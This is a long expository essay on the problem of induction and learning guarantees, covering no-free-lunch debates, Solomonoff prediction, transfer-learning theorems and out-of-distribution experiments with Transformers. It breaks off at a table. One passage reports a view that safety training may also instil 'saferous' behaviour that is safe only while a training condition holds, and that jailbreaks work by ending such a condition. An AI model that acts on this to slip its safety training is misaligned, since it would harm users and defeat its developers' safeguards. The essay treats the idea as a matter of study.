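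Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, accepts the regret bounds but not the claim that meta-induction solves Hume's problem of induction. He maintains that as many priors favour one method as another, so methods tie when averaged evenly over all priors, as they do under a uniform prior. He calls the advantage of meta-induction a head-to-head distinction, meaning that one method can be far better than another on a few sequences and slightly worse on many while their averages are equal. In his view, conventional Bayesian decision theory gives no reason to prefer a method for this advantage. He also doubts that the bounds are very relevant to science, where people compare a handful of theories and seldom revise them after each new observation.

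Wolpert's example compares cross-validation with anti-cross-validation, which picks whichever candidate predicted the held-back data worse. One of the two candidates always predicts the more common answer in the training data, and the other always predicts the less common one. If every input has the same answer, cross-validation is always right and anti-cross-validation always wrong. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that some other prior reverses this ranking. A simple one makes every answer in the training data 1 and every other answer 0. He concludes that, in this sense, no method is "guaranteed to be successful, no matter the course of nature, if any method is".

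Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that averaging evenly over all priors amounts to assuming a uniform prior. The mathematics supports him. For example, three yes/no answers can form eight sequences, and a prior gives each sequence a probability, with the eight probabilities adding up to 1. If all priors count equally, each sequence has an average probability of 1/8 by symmetry. A method's expected loss under a prior is the sum of its losses on the eight sequences, weighted by their probabilities. Its average expected loss over all priors is therefore its expected loss under the average prior, which is the uniform prior that Schurz objects to.

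His own illustration fits less well. He takes a single event with an unknown chance p, averages evenly over p, and gets 1/2, which is uniform for one event. But for a long sequence with the same p throughout, the same average is the prior that let a learner grow confident about Goodman's bags, and learning helps under that prior. Schurz's reply works because Wolpert averages over every prior, including those under which events don't share a common chance.

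Schurz answers the objection from anti-cross-validation by saying that his theorem covers only accessible methods. If meta-induction has access to anti-cross-validation's predictions, it will come to match that method's success wherever anti-cross-validation is best. That is correct, but meta-induction with anti-cross-validation added has an opposite of its own, which is not among the methods it can access.

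The dispute also depends on how to count losses. The exact tie holds when predictions are scored only as right or wrong. If the loss is instead the squared distance between prediction and outcome, and the outcomes are tosses of a fair coin, predicting 1/2 gives a loss of 0.25 every time, while predicting 0 or 1 gives an average loss of 0.5. The cautious prediction therefore does better even though the outcomes have no pattern. Schurz gives two reasons to favor meta-induction in the short run: it protects against large losses, and it can exploit patterns. He concedes that these advantages come with a small regret.

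Wolpert is right that no comparison of averages can favour meta-induction without a view of which worlds are likely. But the regret bound holds on each sequence separately. Someone who has a list of methods but no idea how likely each possible world is therefore has a reason to follow the mixture rather than any single method. This justifies a policy over a long run of predictions. It doesn't answer Hume's question of why anyone should expect the next case to resemble the last, because the bound holds even when the next case is different.

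### A rival for every program

Since every list leaves something out, one could try to include every computable predictor. Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor of this kind in 1964, and Leonid Levin made the mathematics rigorous a few years later. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) presents it as a combination of Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the facts and Occam's razor, which favors the simple ones.

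The starting point is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, put Solomonoff's question simply: how likely is the machine to produce a particular string if one feeds it programs at random? If each bit of the program is the toss of a fair coin, a given program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ). The Solomonoff prior of a string x is therefore

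M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ) over all programs whose output begins with x,

where the sum leaves out any program that merely adds unused bits to a shorter one on the list. The predicted probability that the next digit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x). This is a mixture, and the weight of a rival is 2^(−ℓ) if ℓ is the length of the code that tells the machine to imitate it. By the mixture bound, the regret against it is at most ℓ bits on any sequence.

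These weights count against the overhypothesis V, that bags so far have one colour each and all later bags are mixed. A program for "the same until task 1,000, then the opposite" has to contain the number 1,000, which takes 19 bits in a simple code that marks where the number ends. A program for "the same for ever" needs no such number, so its weight is about 2^19, or half a million, times larger. If the change does come at task 1,000, the bound still holds, but a learner with this prior may lose about 20 bits on that one answer, having given it a probability of about one in a million.

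No computer can run this predictor. Because of the halting problem, no general procedure can tell programs that are slow to print their next digit from programs that never will, so a computer can never finish the sum. A more basic obstacle is Putnam's argument that for each learning machine one can build another that learns more. On a sequence built to contradict a computable predictor, the predictor loses at least 1 bit on every digit while the program that generates the sequence loses nothing, so the predictor's regret keeps growing. No computable predictor can therefore have a fixed limit on its regret against every computable rival.

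One can still run more and more programs for longer and longer, and the resulting estimates converge on Solomonoff's predictions. But Sterkenburg explains that the estimates can move away from the right value as well as towards it, so nobody can know how far off the current one is. Anyone who has to predict must stop at some point. If a computable rule decides when, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no computable rule decides, nobody can carry out the method. He concludes that there can be no universal method of prediction.

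Limiting the rivals to computable ones is still a considerable improvement on assuming that the world is computable. Sterkenburg distinguishes two claims about a mixture over all computable probability distributions. The mixture is reliable if one of those distributions generates the data, which is an assumption about nature. It is also nearly as good as any computable rival on any data, which requires assuming only that the rivals are algorithms. But in light of Putnam's argument, the mixture isn't itself an algorithm, so it isn't a method people could use.

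### Simplicity from a vantage point

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Ebtekar and colleagues, whose no-free-lunch theorem for sequences of problems ruled out learning a bias from experience alone, accept that there is no absolute simplicity. They propose measuring how accessible a predictor is to whoever is making the prediction. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with an internet connection can retrieve it with a command of a few dozen characters, and someone who knows the play needs only its title. They call all the information available to whoever is making the prediction an "information vantage point".

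The formal setup is a universal computer U that can read a fixed, possibly infinite string of data q, such as a snapshot of the World Wide Web. M^q(x) is the probability that a random program with access to q prints something that begins with x. The predictor based on M^q follows Solomonoff's idea, but a program can now be short because it can read most of the information it needs from q. The predictor's total log loss on x is KM^q(x) = log₂(1/M^q(x)).

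Now take any rival predictor μ_p, where p is its code. The advantage that p could give is the amount by which the ideal predictor's loss would fall if it could also read p:

MI^q(p : x) = KM^q(x) − KM^(p,q)(x).

Ebtekar and colleagues call this the algorithmic mutual information between p and x relative to q. Their Theorem 3 states that on every sequence x

L(M^q, x) − L(μ_p, x) ≤ MI^q(p : x) + c,

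where c depends only on the choice of U. (A sharper version subtracts the information about x that q contains and p lacks.) The proof is short. An ideal predictor that can read p can run p, so apart from a constant it loses no more than the rival does. The regret of a predictor that can't read p is then at most the difference that reading p would make.

A rival can do much better than M^q only if its code contains information about the data that the vantage point lacks. For example, a program containing next year's football results could qualify, but one padded with a billion random digits would not, because the digits are unrelated to the results. A companion theorem shows that a short program, even with a supply of random bits, can't be expected to produce a rival with more of this information than the program's own length. If all physical processes are computable, then so is an engineer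 designing a predictor, who can put into it only information that was already available. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that no realistic alternative can be substantially better than M^q, though M^q itself may predict badly.

A weaker form of the theorem is easier to apply. The mutual information is at most KM^q(p), roughly the number of bits needed to specify the rival from the vantage point. The table divides this number by the number of yes/no predictions and ignores c. A predictor that always assigns 50% loses 1 bit per prediction, so a limit of 1 bit or more is useless.

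| Rival | Bits to specify it | Predictions | Limit on regret per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| short program | 20 | 1,000 | 0.02 bits |
| short program | 20 | 20 | 1 bit |
| network of a billion bits, not available | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 bits |
| the same network, stored where programs can fetch it | 20 | 1,000 | 0.02 bits |

In the first row, if the 20-bit program always gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, the ideal predictor does as well as one that gives it 0.888. Twenty bits is less than three characters of text, but enough to pick out one item from a list of a million. The first-bit question of world B would also be in the first row, whatever the earlier tasks were, because the program that answers it is one of the shortest there is.

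The billion-bit bound in the third row adds nothing, because one of the ideal predictor's programs tosses coins, which already keeps its loss on 1,000 answers from being much above 1,000 bits. The real regret may be small, since most of the network's billion bits may have no bearing on the task, but that depends on the mutual information, which nobody can compute. A published network, by contrast, can be fetched like any other item.

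The constant c also matters. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that one can choose U to keep the constants in their results small. But if c were 500 bits, the limit in the first row would be 0.52 bits per prediction, more than half of what a coin-tosser loses.

Ebtekar and colleagues compare two ways of treating old tasks when a learner meets an unprecedented one. A lifelong learner treats all tasks as one long sequence, and its total regret against a 20-bit rival is at most 20 bits however many tasks there are. A learner that restarts for each task keeps the old tasks in q, where programs can consult them, but returns to its original weights. Its regret against the rival is at most 20 bits on each task separately, so after 1,000 tasks the limit on the total is 20,000 bits. But it never becomes certain that the future will be like the past. After a long run of zeros, the probability the lifelong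 learner gives to a 1 falls towards zero, while the probability the restarting learner gives stays above a fixed positive number however long the run is. The restarting learner therefore has the more useful guarantee for a task unlike the others, provided the task involves enough predictions.

All of this requires log loss, under which a learner can hedge. If a learner must answer yes or no and loses 1 for each mistake, then for any fixed rule there is a sequence on which it is wrong every time. On that sequence, either "always yes" or "always no" is right at least half the time. The learner's regret against that rule is at least 500 over 1,000 answers, yet the rule takes only a few bits to specify, so the theorem fails. Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that such sequences arise naturally and suggest that a weaker bound may hold, which they leave to later work.

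### Whether trained models come close

Ebtekar and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that frontier AI systems roughly approximate this ideal. Part of it concerns what networks tend to compute before any training. Gon Buzaglo and colleagues proved that the settings of a wide network correspond disproportionately often to functions that a much narrower network could also compute. A random search through the settings is therefore more likely to find a simple function, which fits experiments in which random search generalised well. Narrow networks are related to short programs because a small network can encode a small logical circuit. Work by Arthur Jacot suggests another mechanism, in which a certain measure of a network's size tracks the smallest circuit for the same function. Ebtekar and colleagues also cite Mingard and colleagues' paper on an inbuilt Occam's razor.

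Several proofs show that Transformers that write out intermediate steps approach the power of a universal computer, which a predictor needs to compete with all programs. But being able to run any program, as a laptop can, doesn't mean a network tends to find the shortest one that fits the data.

The closest match to Solomonoff's idea is a network that Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained to predict the output of random programs run with a time limit. Without any real data, the network learnt to approximate Solomonoff's predictor from the examples in its input. Others have argued that in-context learning in language models resembles Bayesian inference, or even Solomonoff's version of it. But a theorem by Ebtekar and colleagues implies that training on the output of random programs can't by itself explain success on inputs that the training didn't include. Some of that success must come from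 a bias that the network had before training.

They also leave open whether the bias towards narrow networks extends to all short programs and what happens under practical training methods, which are not random search. They don't measure a frontier model's regret against short programs, although one could do so for a finite set. The evidence makes it plausible that large networks are biased towards simple functions in some sense, but it doesn't show that their loss on an unfamiliar task stays within 20 bits of every 20-bit program's.

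### Which computer, and whose

The most common objection to Solomonoff's theory is its dependence on the reference machine. Any two universal machines can imitate each other, so program lengths on one differ from those on the other by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that for any distribution over sequences up to a chosen length, there is a universal machine whose prior matches it. On one such machine, all sequences of 1,000 answers are equally probable, so the first 999 answers would not help its user predict the last.

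Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) connects this to Goodman's emeralds. A string of zeros is simpler than ten zeros followed by ones on a natural machine, but the order is reversed on a "gruesome" machine with different basic operations. Solomonoff's theory gives no basis for choosing between the machines, so it gives no reason to expect green emeralds rather than grue ones. Defenders usually reply that the predictions of all these priors converge as the data grow, which is true of the ideal versions with probability 1 according to each prior. To the objection that the ideal versions are uncomputable, they usually reply that people can use computable approximations. Neth argues that these replies conflict. By Putnam's argument, each computable approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and different approximations can exclude different sequences. When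 they do, there is a positive probability that the same evidence will move them towards complete disagreement. Defenders must therefore give up either convergence or computable approximations.

One response is to look for a privileged machine. Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, proposes to measure a program by the physical volume of the machine that produces the message. Ebtekar and colleagues have less need for a privileged machine. If several machines are available, q can contain an interpreter for each, and using one lengthens a description by the length of a pointer to it. A gruesome machine that nobody has built would have to be written out in full, so hypotheses that are short on that machine would have long descriptions on the machines people actually have.

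This is a good way to decide which rivals to worry about, but it doesn't answer Neth's complaint, because people finding "green" easier to compute than "grue" has no evident connection with the colour of the next emerald. Ebtekar and colleagues don't claim one, and they write that nobody can be sure the world has any structure. They also apply the riddle to AI safety. If some condition held throughout training, training a system on safe responses also trained it on "saferous" ones, which are safe while the condition holds and dangerous otherwise. They see most jailbreaks, the prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training, as ways of ending such a condition.

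Sterkenburg instead objects to the idea that the theory vindicates Occam's razor. Drawing the random programs from a biased source instead of fair coin tosses gives the same set of universal priors, but without the neat link between short programs and high probability. These predictors are good because they give some weight to every rival in the class, and preferring simple rivals adds nothing to the proof. He also finds it unnatural to identify the possible methods of prediction with the class that the theory needs. Because some programs stop printing, that class includes predictors whose probabilities for the next digit add up to less than 1.

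A trained network is a computable predictor, so the ideal's guarantee can't transfer to it. Suppose the network is public and therefore part of the vantage point. A program that fetches the network, computes its prediction and outputs the opposite is very short. On the sequence this program generates, the network loses at least 1 bit per answer while the program loses nothing, which Theorem 3 rules out for M^q. Such a sequence requires an adversary who can query the network, which is plausible for a public model.

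Approximating the ideal by brute force is impractical. One can run all programs in parallel and give each n-bit program a 2^(−n) share of the computing time. This is competitive with any short, fast program, but the slowdown is exponential in that program's length. It is a factor of about a million for a 20-bit program and about 10^30 for a 100-bit program. Networks avoid this slowdown by not searching through all programs, so on a new task they may miss a short program that fits.

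## Guarantees from structure that old and new tasks share

A learner that can't search every program has to search a smaller set, and old tasks can help it choose that set if they have something in common with the next task. Baxter's features for recognising characters work this way, but his guarantee also needs the task-IID assumption. Theorists have since proved guarantees without it by assuming instead that all the tasks share a structure and that the old tasks together reveal enough of it to cover the new one.

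### Two features and a hundred inputs

In the simplest case, an input x is a list of d numbers, and the correct output in each task is a weighted sum of them plus noise. Learning a task on its own means estimating d weights. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, assume that each task's list of weights has the form

θ = Bw,

where B is a matrix with d rows and k columns that all tasks share, and w is a short list of k numbers that belongs to one task. The columns of B define k features of the input, and w says how much each feature counts.

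Suppose d is 100, k is 2, and the hundred inputs are independent and have equal variance. The two features are u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₃ − x₄, but the learner doesn't know this. The task with w = (3, −5) is to predict 3u − 5v.

If the learner masters the tasks (1, 0) and (0, 1), it has found u and v. Every other task built on B is a combination of u and v, so the learner needs to find only two numbers for a new task. Without noise, two examples are enough, compared with 100 for a learner that starts from nothing.

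If the training tasks are (1, 0) and (2, 0) instead, both depend on u alone. The learner finds u, but any second feature fits the training data equally well. When the next task is (0, 1), a second feature picked at random from the remaining directions accounts on average for 1/99 of the variation in v. Neither more examples nor more tasks of the form (a, 0) help. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, state the general rule that if no training task uses some component of the shared features, the learner can't distinguish it from a spurious one, so it can't transfer to a task that needs it. The short vectors of the training tasks must therefore together cover all k directions, a condition called task diversity.

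Du and colleagues turn this into a bound on the extra error caused by imperfect learning. The learner has T training tasks with n₁ examples each, and n₂ examples of the new task. The table gives the bound as a multiple of the noise variance, without constants and logarithms, for the case where the inputs have the same distribution in every task.

| New task | Limit on extra error | d = 100, k = 2, T = 50, n₁ = 1,000, n₂ = 200 |
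|---|---|---|
| learnt without the old tasks | d/n₂ | 0.5 |
| short vector drawn at random, with no favoured direction | kd/(n₁T) + k/n₂ | 0.014 |
| any fixed short vector | k²d/(n₁T) + k²/n₁ + k/n₂ | 0.022 |

The bound in the last row holds for each new task separately, so the task's probability under some environment is irrelevant. If every training task used only one of the two features, the task 3u − 5v would be off-support. Baxter's Theorem 2 would then give no guarantee for it, but this bound would cover it as well as any other task. The new task's short vector must have about the same norm as the old ones, because a norm ten times larger multiplies the squared error from imperfect features by 100.

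The bound also avoids a limitation of the task-IID assumption. Andreas Maurer and colleagues showed in 2016 that under this assumption alone, a bound on a new task's error can't in general shrink faster than 1/√T, even with unlimited examples of each training task. With shared features, more examples per task do help. The theorem needs at least 2k training tasks, which is four here, whereas Theorem 2 required about 130,000 in the earlier calculation.

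Neither assumption implies the other, because IID tasks may share no structure, and tasks that share B may arrive in any order, including one chosen by an adversary.

### Degrees of coverage

Tripuraneni and colleagues extend the idea to tasks of the form f(h(x)), where h is any shared representation, such as the lower layers of a neural network, and f is a final step specific to the task. They compare the extra loss that a wrong representation h′ causes on average over the training tasks with the extra loss it causes on the worst task in a stated set of new tasks. The training tasks are diverse to degree ν if, for every h′, the worst-case extra loss is at most 1/ν times the average, plus a small allowance. So a representation that causes little extra loss on diverse training tasks also causes little on the new ones.

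In their model of yes/no tasks with linear features, ν is proportional to the average squared strength of the training vectors in their weakest direction. That average is 0.5 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), zero for (1, 0) and (2, 0), and about 0.0025 for (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). The last pair reveals v only through a small difference between the tasks, which noise can easily hide. The part of the bound that comes from learning the features is inversely proportional to ν and to the square root of the number of examples. To make it as small for the last pair as for (1, 0) and (0, 1), the learner would need 40,000 times as many examples of each training task.

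The training inputs also need to cover the new task's inputs. If x₃ and x₄ were always equal in training, v would always be zero, and no model could learn it from the training tasks. Du and colleagues require that, in at least a constant fraction of the training tasks, the inputs vary at least c times as much in every direction as the new task's inputs do. The error from learning the features grows in proportion to 1/c. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that all tasks share one input distribution. *Transformers as Algorithms* (2023) applies task diversity to in-context learning and similarly notes that a model may fail on a new task if its prompt is longer than any seen in training.

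### A task not built on B

Now suppose the new task is to predict x₅₀, with the same training data as before. The features u and v contain no information about x₅₀, so no combination of them predicts it better than always guessing the average, however well the learner knows them. This is the same situation as world B of the ten-bit experiment, with x₅₀ in place of the first bit.

The theorems exclude this case by assuming that the new task belongs to the same class as the training tasks, a condition Tripuraneni and colleagues call realizability. A small violation adds only a small error. If the new task is u + 0.1x₅₀, the error that remains after learning u perfectly is 1% of the variance of x₅₀.

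One of their theorems explicitly allows new tasks to differ somewhat from the training tasks. In it, each task's output follows an increasing curve applied to a single weighted sum of the inputs, and each task has its own curve. The guarantee covers any new curve that lies within ε of a weighted average of the training curves, and ε is added to the bound. But the weights on the inputs must be the same in every task.

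### Shared steps

Tasks can also share steps that occur in different combinations. Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, consider tasks with T steps, each performing one of D possible operations, which gives D^T tasks. A learner that knows every operation available at every step can identify the steps of a new combination one at a time from a few examples.

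If n training tasks are drawn uniformly and independently, the probability that a particular operation never appears at a particular step is (1 − 1/D)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−n/D). There are DT pairs of operation and step, so with n = D ln(100DT), the chance that any pair is missing is at most 1%. For 15 operations and seven steps, about 139 training tasks are enough, although the operations can be combined in 171 million ways. Their theorem requires this number of training tasks, with unlimited examples of each, and limits the chance of failure on a new task to 2%.

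They tested the idea on parity tasks, which ask whether the number of ones in certain secret positions of a string is odd. With 15 bits and seven secret positions, there are 6,435 tasks. A Transformer learnt to write down the running answer after each secret position. After training on 122 tasks, it was right more than 95% of the time on unseen tasks. In a smaller version with 45 tasks, a Transformer that gave only the final answer did little better than chance on new tasks, however many it had trained on. Without the intermediate answers, each task is a single step with its own operation, so the tasks share no parts that the model could learn.

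Abedsoltan and colleagues ran two further experiments with ten bits and three secret positions, one testing a new combination of familiar parts and the other testing a new part. In the first, they removed from training all eight tasks whose secret positions included both 4 and 6. The model had seen each position separately, and it scored 96.2% on the missing tasks. In the second, they removed the 20 tasks in which position 5 came second. The model scored 45.6% on those tasks, no better than guessing, although it could train on the other 100 and had seen position 5 in first and third place.

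A person would probably regard "look at position 5" as one skill, whichever step it belongs to, but the network had apparently learnt a separate operation for each step. In terms of the linear example, looking at position 5 in the second step was a direction that no training task used. The system may thus learn more parts than the designer lists as shared, and the training tasks have to cover all the parts it learns.

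Language models have more trouble combining skills. *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (2025) reports experiments in which models learnt three skills separately and then had to use them together without having seen an example of the combination. The best method got exactly the right answer on 86.7% of string-manipulation problems, but got full marks only 33.1% of the time on Skill-Mix, which tests several language skills in one piece of writing.

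### Shared causes

A change in circumstances can break some regularities and leave others intact. Suppose the severity of an illness is the sum of a patient's exposure and an independent random term, each with a variance of 1, and doctors in the training hospitals give a dose equal to the severity. A model that predicts severity from the dose is always right in those hospitals, while one that uses exposure has a mean squared error of 1. A new hospital gives twice the dose. The first model now predicts twice the true severity and has a mean squared error of 2, while the second model's error is still 1.

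Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, build a method on this difference. If nobody intervenes on the outcome, its distribution given all its direct causes stays the same whatever happens to the other variables. Their method takes data from several environments, without needing to know what changed between them. It finds every set of variables that predicts the outcome in the same way in all the environments, and reports only the variables common to all these sets. With high probability, one of these sets is the true set of causes, so the method rarely reports a false cause.

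The method needs environments that differ in a useful way. If all the training hospitals follow the same dosing rule, the relation between dose and severity is just as stable as the relation between exposure and severity. In the extreme case where the environments are identical and the variables are normally distributed, every set of variables passes the test. The sets then have no variable in common, so the method returns none. This is better than guessing, but it doesn't help anyone who has to make a prediction for the new hospital.

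The condition about the outcome corresponds to realizability. If a new strain makes the same exposure twice as harmful, the relation between exposure and severity has changed, and its stability in the old hospitals doesn't help. Peters and colleagues think one can often verify in applications that nobody intervened on the outcome. This is easier to verify for a finished experiment than for a future environment.

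Attempts to build the principle into training have had mixed results. In 2019 Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features for which the same predictor is best in every training environment. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that the practical version of this method can miss natural invariances even in very simple problems like those used to motivate it, and can then do worse in a new environment than ordinary training. The paper also shows that the method is extremely fragile when the learner has only a sample from each environment, as every real learner does.

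### When every task has the same answer

The most favourable structure is for all tasks to have the same best predictor. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) assumes this for classification, so the only question is how quickly a learner can find that predictor from the old data. Each old task has a number ρ that measures how informative its data are about the new task. If ρ is 1, its data are about as useful as data from the new task. If ρ is 2, 10,000 examples are about as useful as 100 from the new task, and if ρ is infinite, they may be useless.

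A learner that knows which old tasks are close to the new one can benefit from all the useful ones, and its error falls as their number grows. Without that knowledge, and with noisy labels and few examples per task, no algorithm can guarantee a better rate than it would get from the new task's examples alone. In this setting, if the new task has no examples, the error stays above a fixed positive level no matter how many old tasks there are.

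This can happen in a simplified example where every task has the same yes-or-no question and the best answer is always "yes". In the new task and 100 old tasks close to it, each label has a 90% probability of being "yes". In a million other old tasks, the probability is only 50.001%. The learner has one label from each old task and none from the new one. If it knows which 100 tasks are close, the majority label among them is almost certain to be "yes". If it can't tell the old tasks apart, it can use only the total count. "Yes" labels are then expected to outnumber "no" labels by 100, with 80 of that margin from the close tasks and 20 from the rest, but chance typically moves the margin by about 1,000 in either direction. The majority label will therefore be right about 54% of the time.

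With 100 labels per task, the close ones would be easy to recognise in this example. Hanneke and Kpotufe leave open whether larger samples per task solve the problem in general. They also identify conditions under which the old data do help:

- When label noise is low enough, pooling all the data is nearly the best possible method.
- Pooling also works if a fixed share of the data comes from close tasks.
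- A ranking of the old tasks by closeness to the new one is enough at any noise level, even without the values of ρ. For slowly drifting data, for example, the most recent task is probably the closest.

The ranking describes how the new task relates to the old ones. In the hard cases it has to come from outside the data, as does the distance between environments in the bounds that allow for a change of tasks. So even when tasks share an answer, the learner still needs to know something about the new task. Du and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the training tasks are diverse and that a constant fraction of them cover the new task's inputs.

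### What can be checked in advance

A developer can test whether the old tasks share a structure. With 50 old tasks, for example, they can find two features using 40 of them, then check whether those features are enough to learn the other ten. They can also estimate the short vectors and check whether they are spread over both directions.

But this last check depends on how many features the developer assumes there are. The tasks (1, 0) and (2, 0) look like poor coverage to someone who knows there are two features, but like perfect coverage to someone who thinks there is only one, since both tasks use it strongly. The data are the same either way, so no test on the old tasks can show whether they cover all of the structure or only half of it.

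Once some examples of the new task arrive, checking whether it shares the old tasks' structure is easier than learning it from scratch. Suppose the developer has 50 examples, fits the two numbers in w, and compares the remaining error with the noise level in the old tasks. If the part of the answer that lies outside the features varies as much as the noise, the remaining variance doubles. For normally distributed data, a test with a 5% false alarm rate will detect this about 95% of the time. Learning the same task from scratch would take at least 100 examples. The developer could therefore discover that the shared features don't fit before having enough examples to learn the task without them. Smaller departures take more examples to detect, but they do less harm.

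### Whether this ends the regress

The theorems arguably escape the regress argument because they don't need the assumption criticized there about how tasks arrive. A guarantee for every task built on B holds regardless of which tasks are common or whether the mixture changes. It covers infinitely many tasks after training on as few as four.

A critic can answer that the argument requires only a possible next task on which the system does badly, such as x₅₀, and doesn't depend on random sampling. The assumption that the next task comes from Q has been replaced by the assumption that it is built on B, and the old data can't establish either. Even the definition of diversity requires someone to specify a set of new tasks in advance.

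The critic is right about the logic, so the regress remains. Making B larger doesn't avoid it either. With 100 features instead of two, B would cover every linear task on the 100 inputs, but a new task would need as many examples as one learnt from scratch, because the bound includes the term k/n₂. Universal priors would reduce this trade-off, but they aren't computable.

One advantage of the assumption about structure is that evidence for it can come from outside the training tasks. For example, a robot arm that has practised with loads of up to five kilograms may now have to lift eight. The new load has probability zero under the training distribution, so the task-IID assumption fails. But by the laws of mechanics, the required force is a weighted sum of known functions of the arm's motion, with weights that depend on the masses. These laws have been tested on many objects other than the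 arm, so an engineer has good reason to believe that the new task is built on the same B, provided that the arm doesn't bend or slip under the extra weight. Nobody knows how to write down a B for the requests that people send to a general-purpose language model, or which requests would fall outside it.

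## Whether trained models solve tasks outside their training distribution

Baxter's Theorem 2 doesn't cover off-support tasks, those with probability zero under the training distribution, but it doesn't imply failure on them either. People who agree on the mathematics can therefore still disagree about what trained models do. Some expect a model to fail on any kind of task that its training excluded, while others expect sufficiently broad training to produce a general method that also works on excluded tasks. This disagreement is hard to settle for a general-purpose language model because nobody can list what its training excluded. In a small experiment, researchers choose the training tasks, so they know which tasks are off-support.

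### What few-shot benchmarks tested

For years, the standard meta-learning benchmarks didn't specify what distribution over tasks they represent. In few-shot image classification, a typical task is to tell five kinds of object apart after seeing five pictures of each. The benchmarks take the training tasks from one set of classes and the test tasks from another. Several theoretical papers that assume IID tasks nevertheless checked their results on these benchmarks. Setlur, Li and Smith (2021), in *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation*, argued that the training and test tasks can't be IID draws from the same distribution.

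In miniImageNet, a widely used benchmark, the training tasks use 64 classes and the test tasks use 20 others. This pattern would be unlikely if all the tasks came from one environment that picks five classes at random from a larger pool, whatever the pool's size. With a pool of 100 classes, 1,000 training tasks would almost certainly use all of them, including the test classes. With a pool of a million, they would use nearly 5,000 classes, not 64. Dividing the classes at random between training and testing doesn't meet the theorem's requirement, which is that tasks be drawn at random, because a task here is a group of five classes.

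Setlur and colleagues then built tests with tasks that really were IID. In one, each task was to recognise characters handwritten by one person, and they divided about 3,500 writers at random into groups for training, validation and testing. In another, each task was to pick out shoes with two particular attributes. The table gives the accuracy of four methods on these tests and on miniImageNet.

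| Method | Handwriting (IID) | Shoes, 1,000 training tasks (IID) | Shoes, 50 training tasks (IID) | miniImageNet (new classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical networks | 94.7% | 86.6% | 77.7% | 76.2% |
| Ridge regression on learnt features | 94.7% | 85.6% | 74.8% | 77.2% |
| Support vector machine on learnt features | 94.2% | 85.1% | 74.1% | 77.7% |
| First-order MAML | not applicable | 80.1% | 69.9% | 76.0% |

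Prototypical networks, which label an image by the nearest class average, came first on the IID tests and third on miniImageNet, while the support vector machine did the reverse. Setlur and colleagues found similar reversals within the standard benchmarks when they compared new images of the training classes with images of new classes. A method's rank on one kind of test therefore poorly predicts its rank on the other.

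They also found that 20 test classes are too few to compare methods reliably. When two methods' true accuracies over 120 classes differed by half a percentage point, testing on 20 randomly chosen classes ranked the worse method higher 15% of the time. In ordinary image classification, testing on a random sample of images reversed a difference of that size only 3% of the time.

All four methods did far better than chance on classes they had not been trained on, so some of what they learned applied to new classes. But the training and test classes are all kinds of photographed object, and nobody had measured how different the two sets of tasks were.

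### The number of training tasks

When tasks are defined by numbers, researchers can control how far the test tasks are from the training tasks. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) defined each task by eight weights. The output was the weighted sum of eight random inputs, plus noise. They drew M sets of weights from a normal distribution and trained a Transformer to predict outputs in sequences of up to 16 examples, each sequence from one of the M tasks. Then they tested it, without further training, on new sets of weights from the same distribution.

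They compared the Transformer with two predictors. The first, which is the best one for the training tasks, assumes that the task is one of the M and averages them, weighting each by how well it fits the examples so far. The second is ridge regression, a form of least squares that favours small weights, which is the best predictor if the task can be any draw from the normal distribution.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the Transformer performed like the predictor that knows only those tasks, doing well on them and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. When the number of tasks was below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768, extra data on the same tasks generally brought the Transformer closer to the predictor that knows only those tasks. Above the threshold, extra data brought it closer to ridge regression, even though the other predictor has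 a lower training loss. The threshold roughly doubled when the number of weights defining each task doubled, which is slow growth considering how much larger the space of possible tasks becomes.

Raventós and colleagues drew the training and test tasks from the same normal distribution. They call the test tasks fundamentally new, and each one did have probability zero under the uniform distribution over the M training tasks. But if the normal distribution is the environment Q, the test tasks are just unseen tasks from Q, as in Baxter's theorem. The experiment shows that a Transformer can generalize from a finite sample of tasks to the environment they came from, but it didn't test a change of environment.

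### Training on part of a sphere

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), Chase Goddard, Lindsay Smith, Vudtiwat Ngampruetikorn and David Schwab again used weighted sums, this time of ten inputs. They required the squares of the weights to add up to 1, so every task is a point on the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. They chose one point as the pole and trained models only on tasks within a certain angle of it, a region called a cap. A cap of 90° is half the sphere, and a cap of 180° is all of it.

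The researchers trained 12 models, with caps from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°. Each model was a ten-layer Transformer in the style of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Each training sequence contained 50 examples of one task. The researchers tested every model on 5°-wide bands of tasks at distances of up to 180° from the pole.

Models trained on caps smaller than about 120° did well inside their cap and worse outside it. Models trained on larger caps did about equally well everywhere, including on the side excluded from training. When the outputs had noise of variance 0.25, the threshold rose to about 135°. Goddard and colleagues found similar transitions in other settings.

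| Setting | Cap at which the model starts to succeed everywhere |
|---|---|
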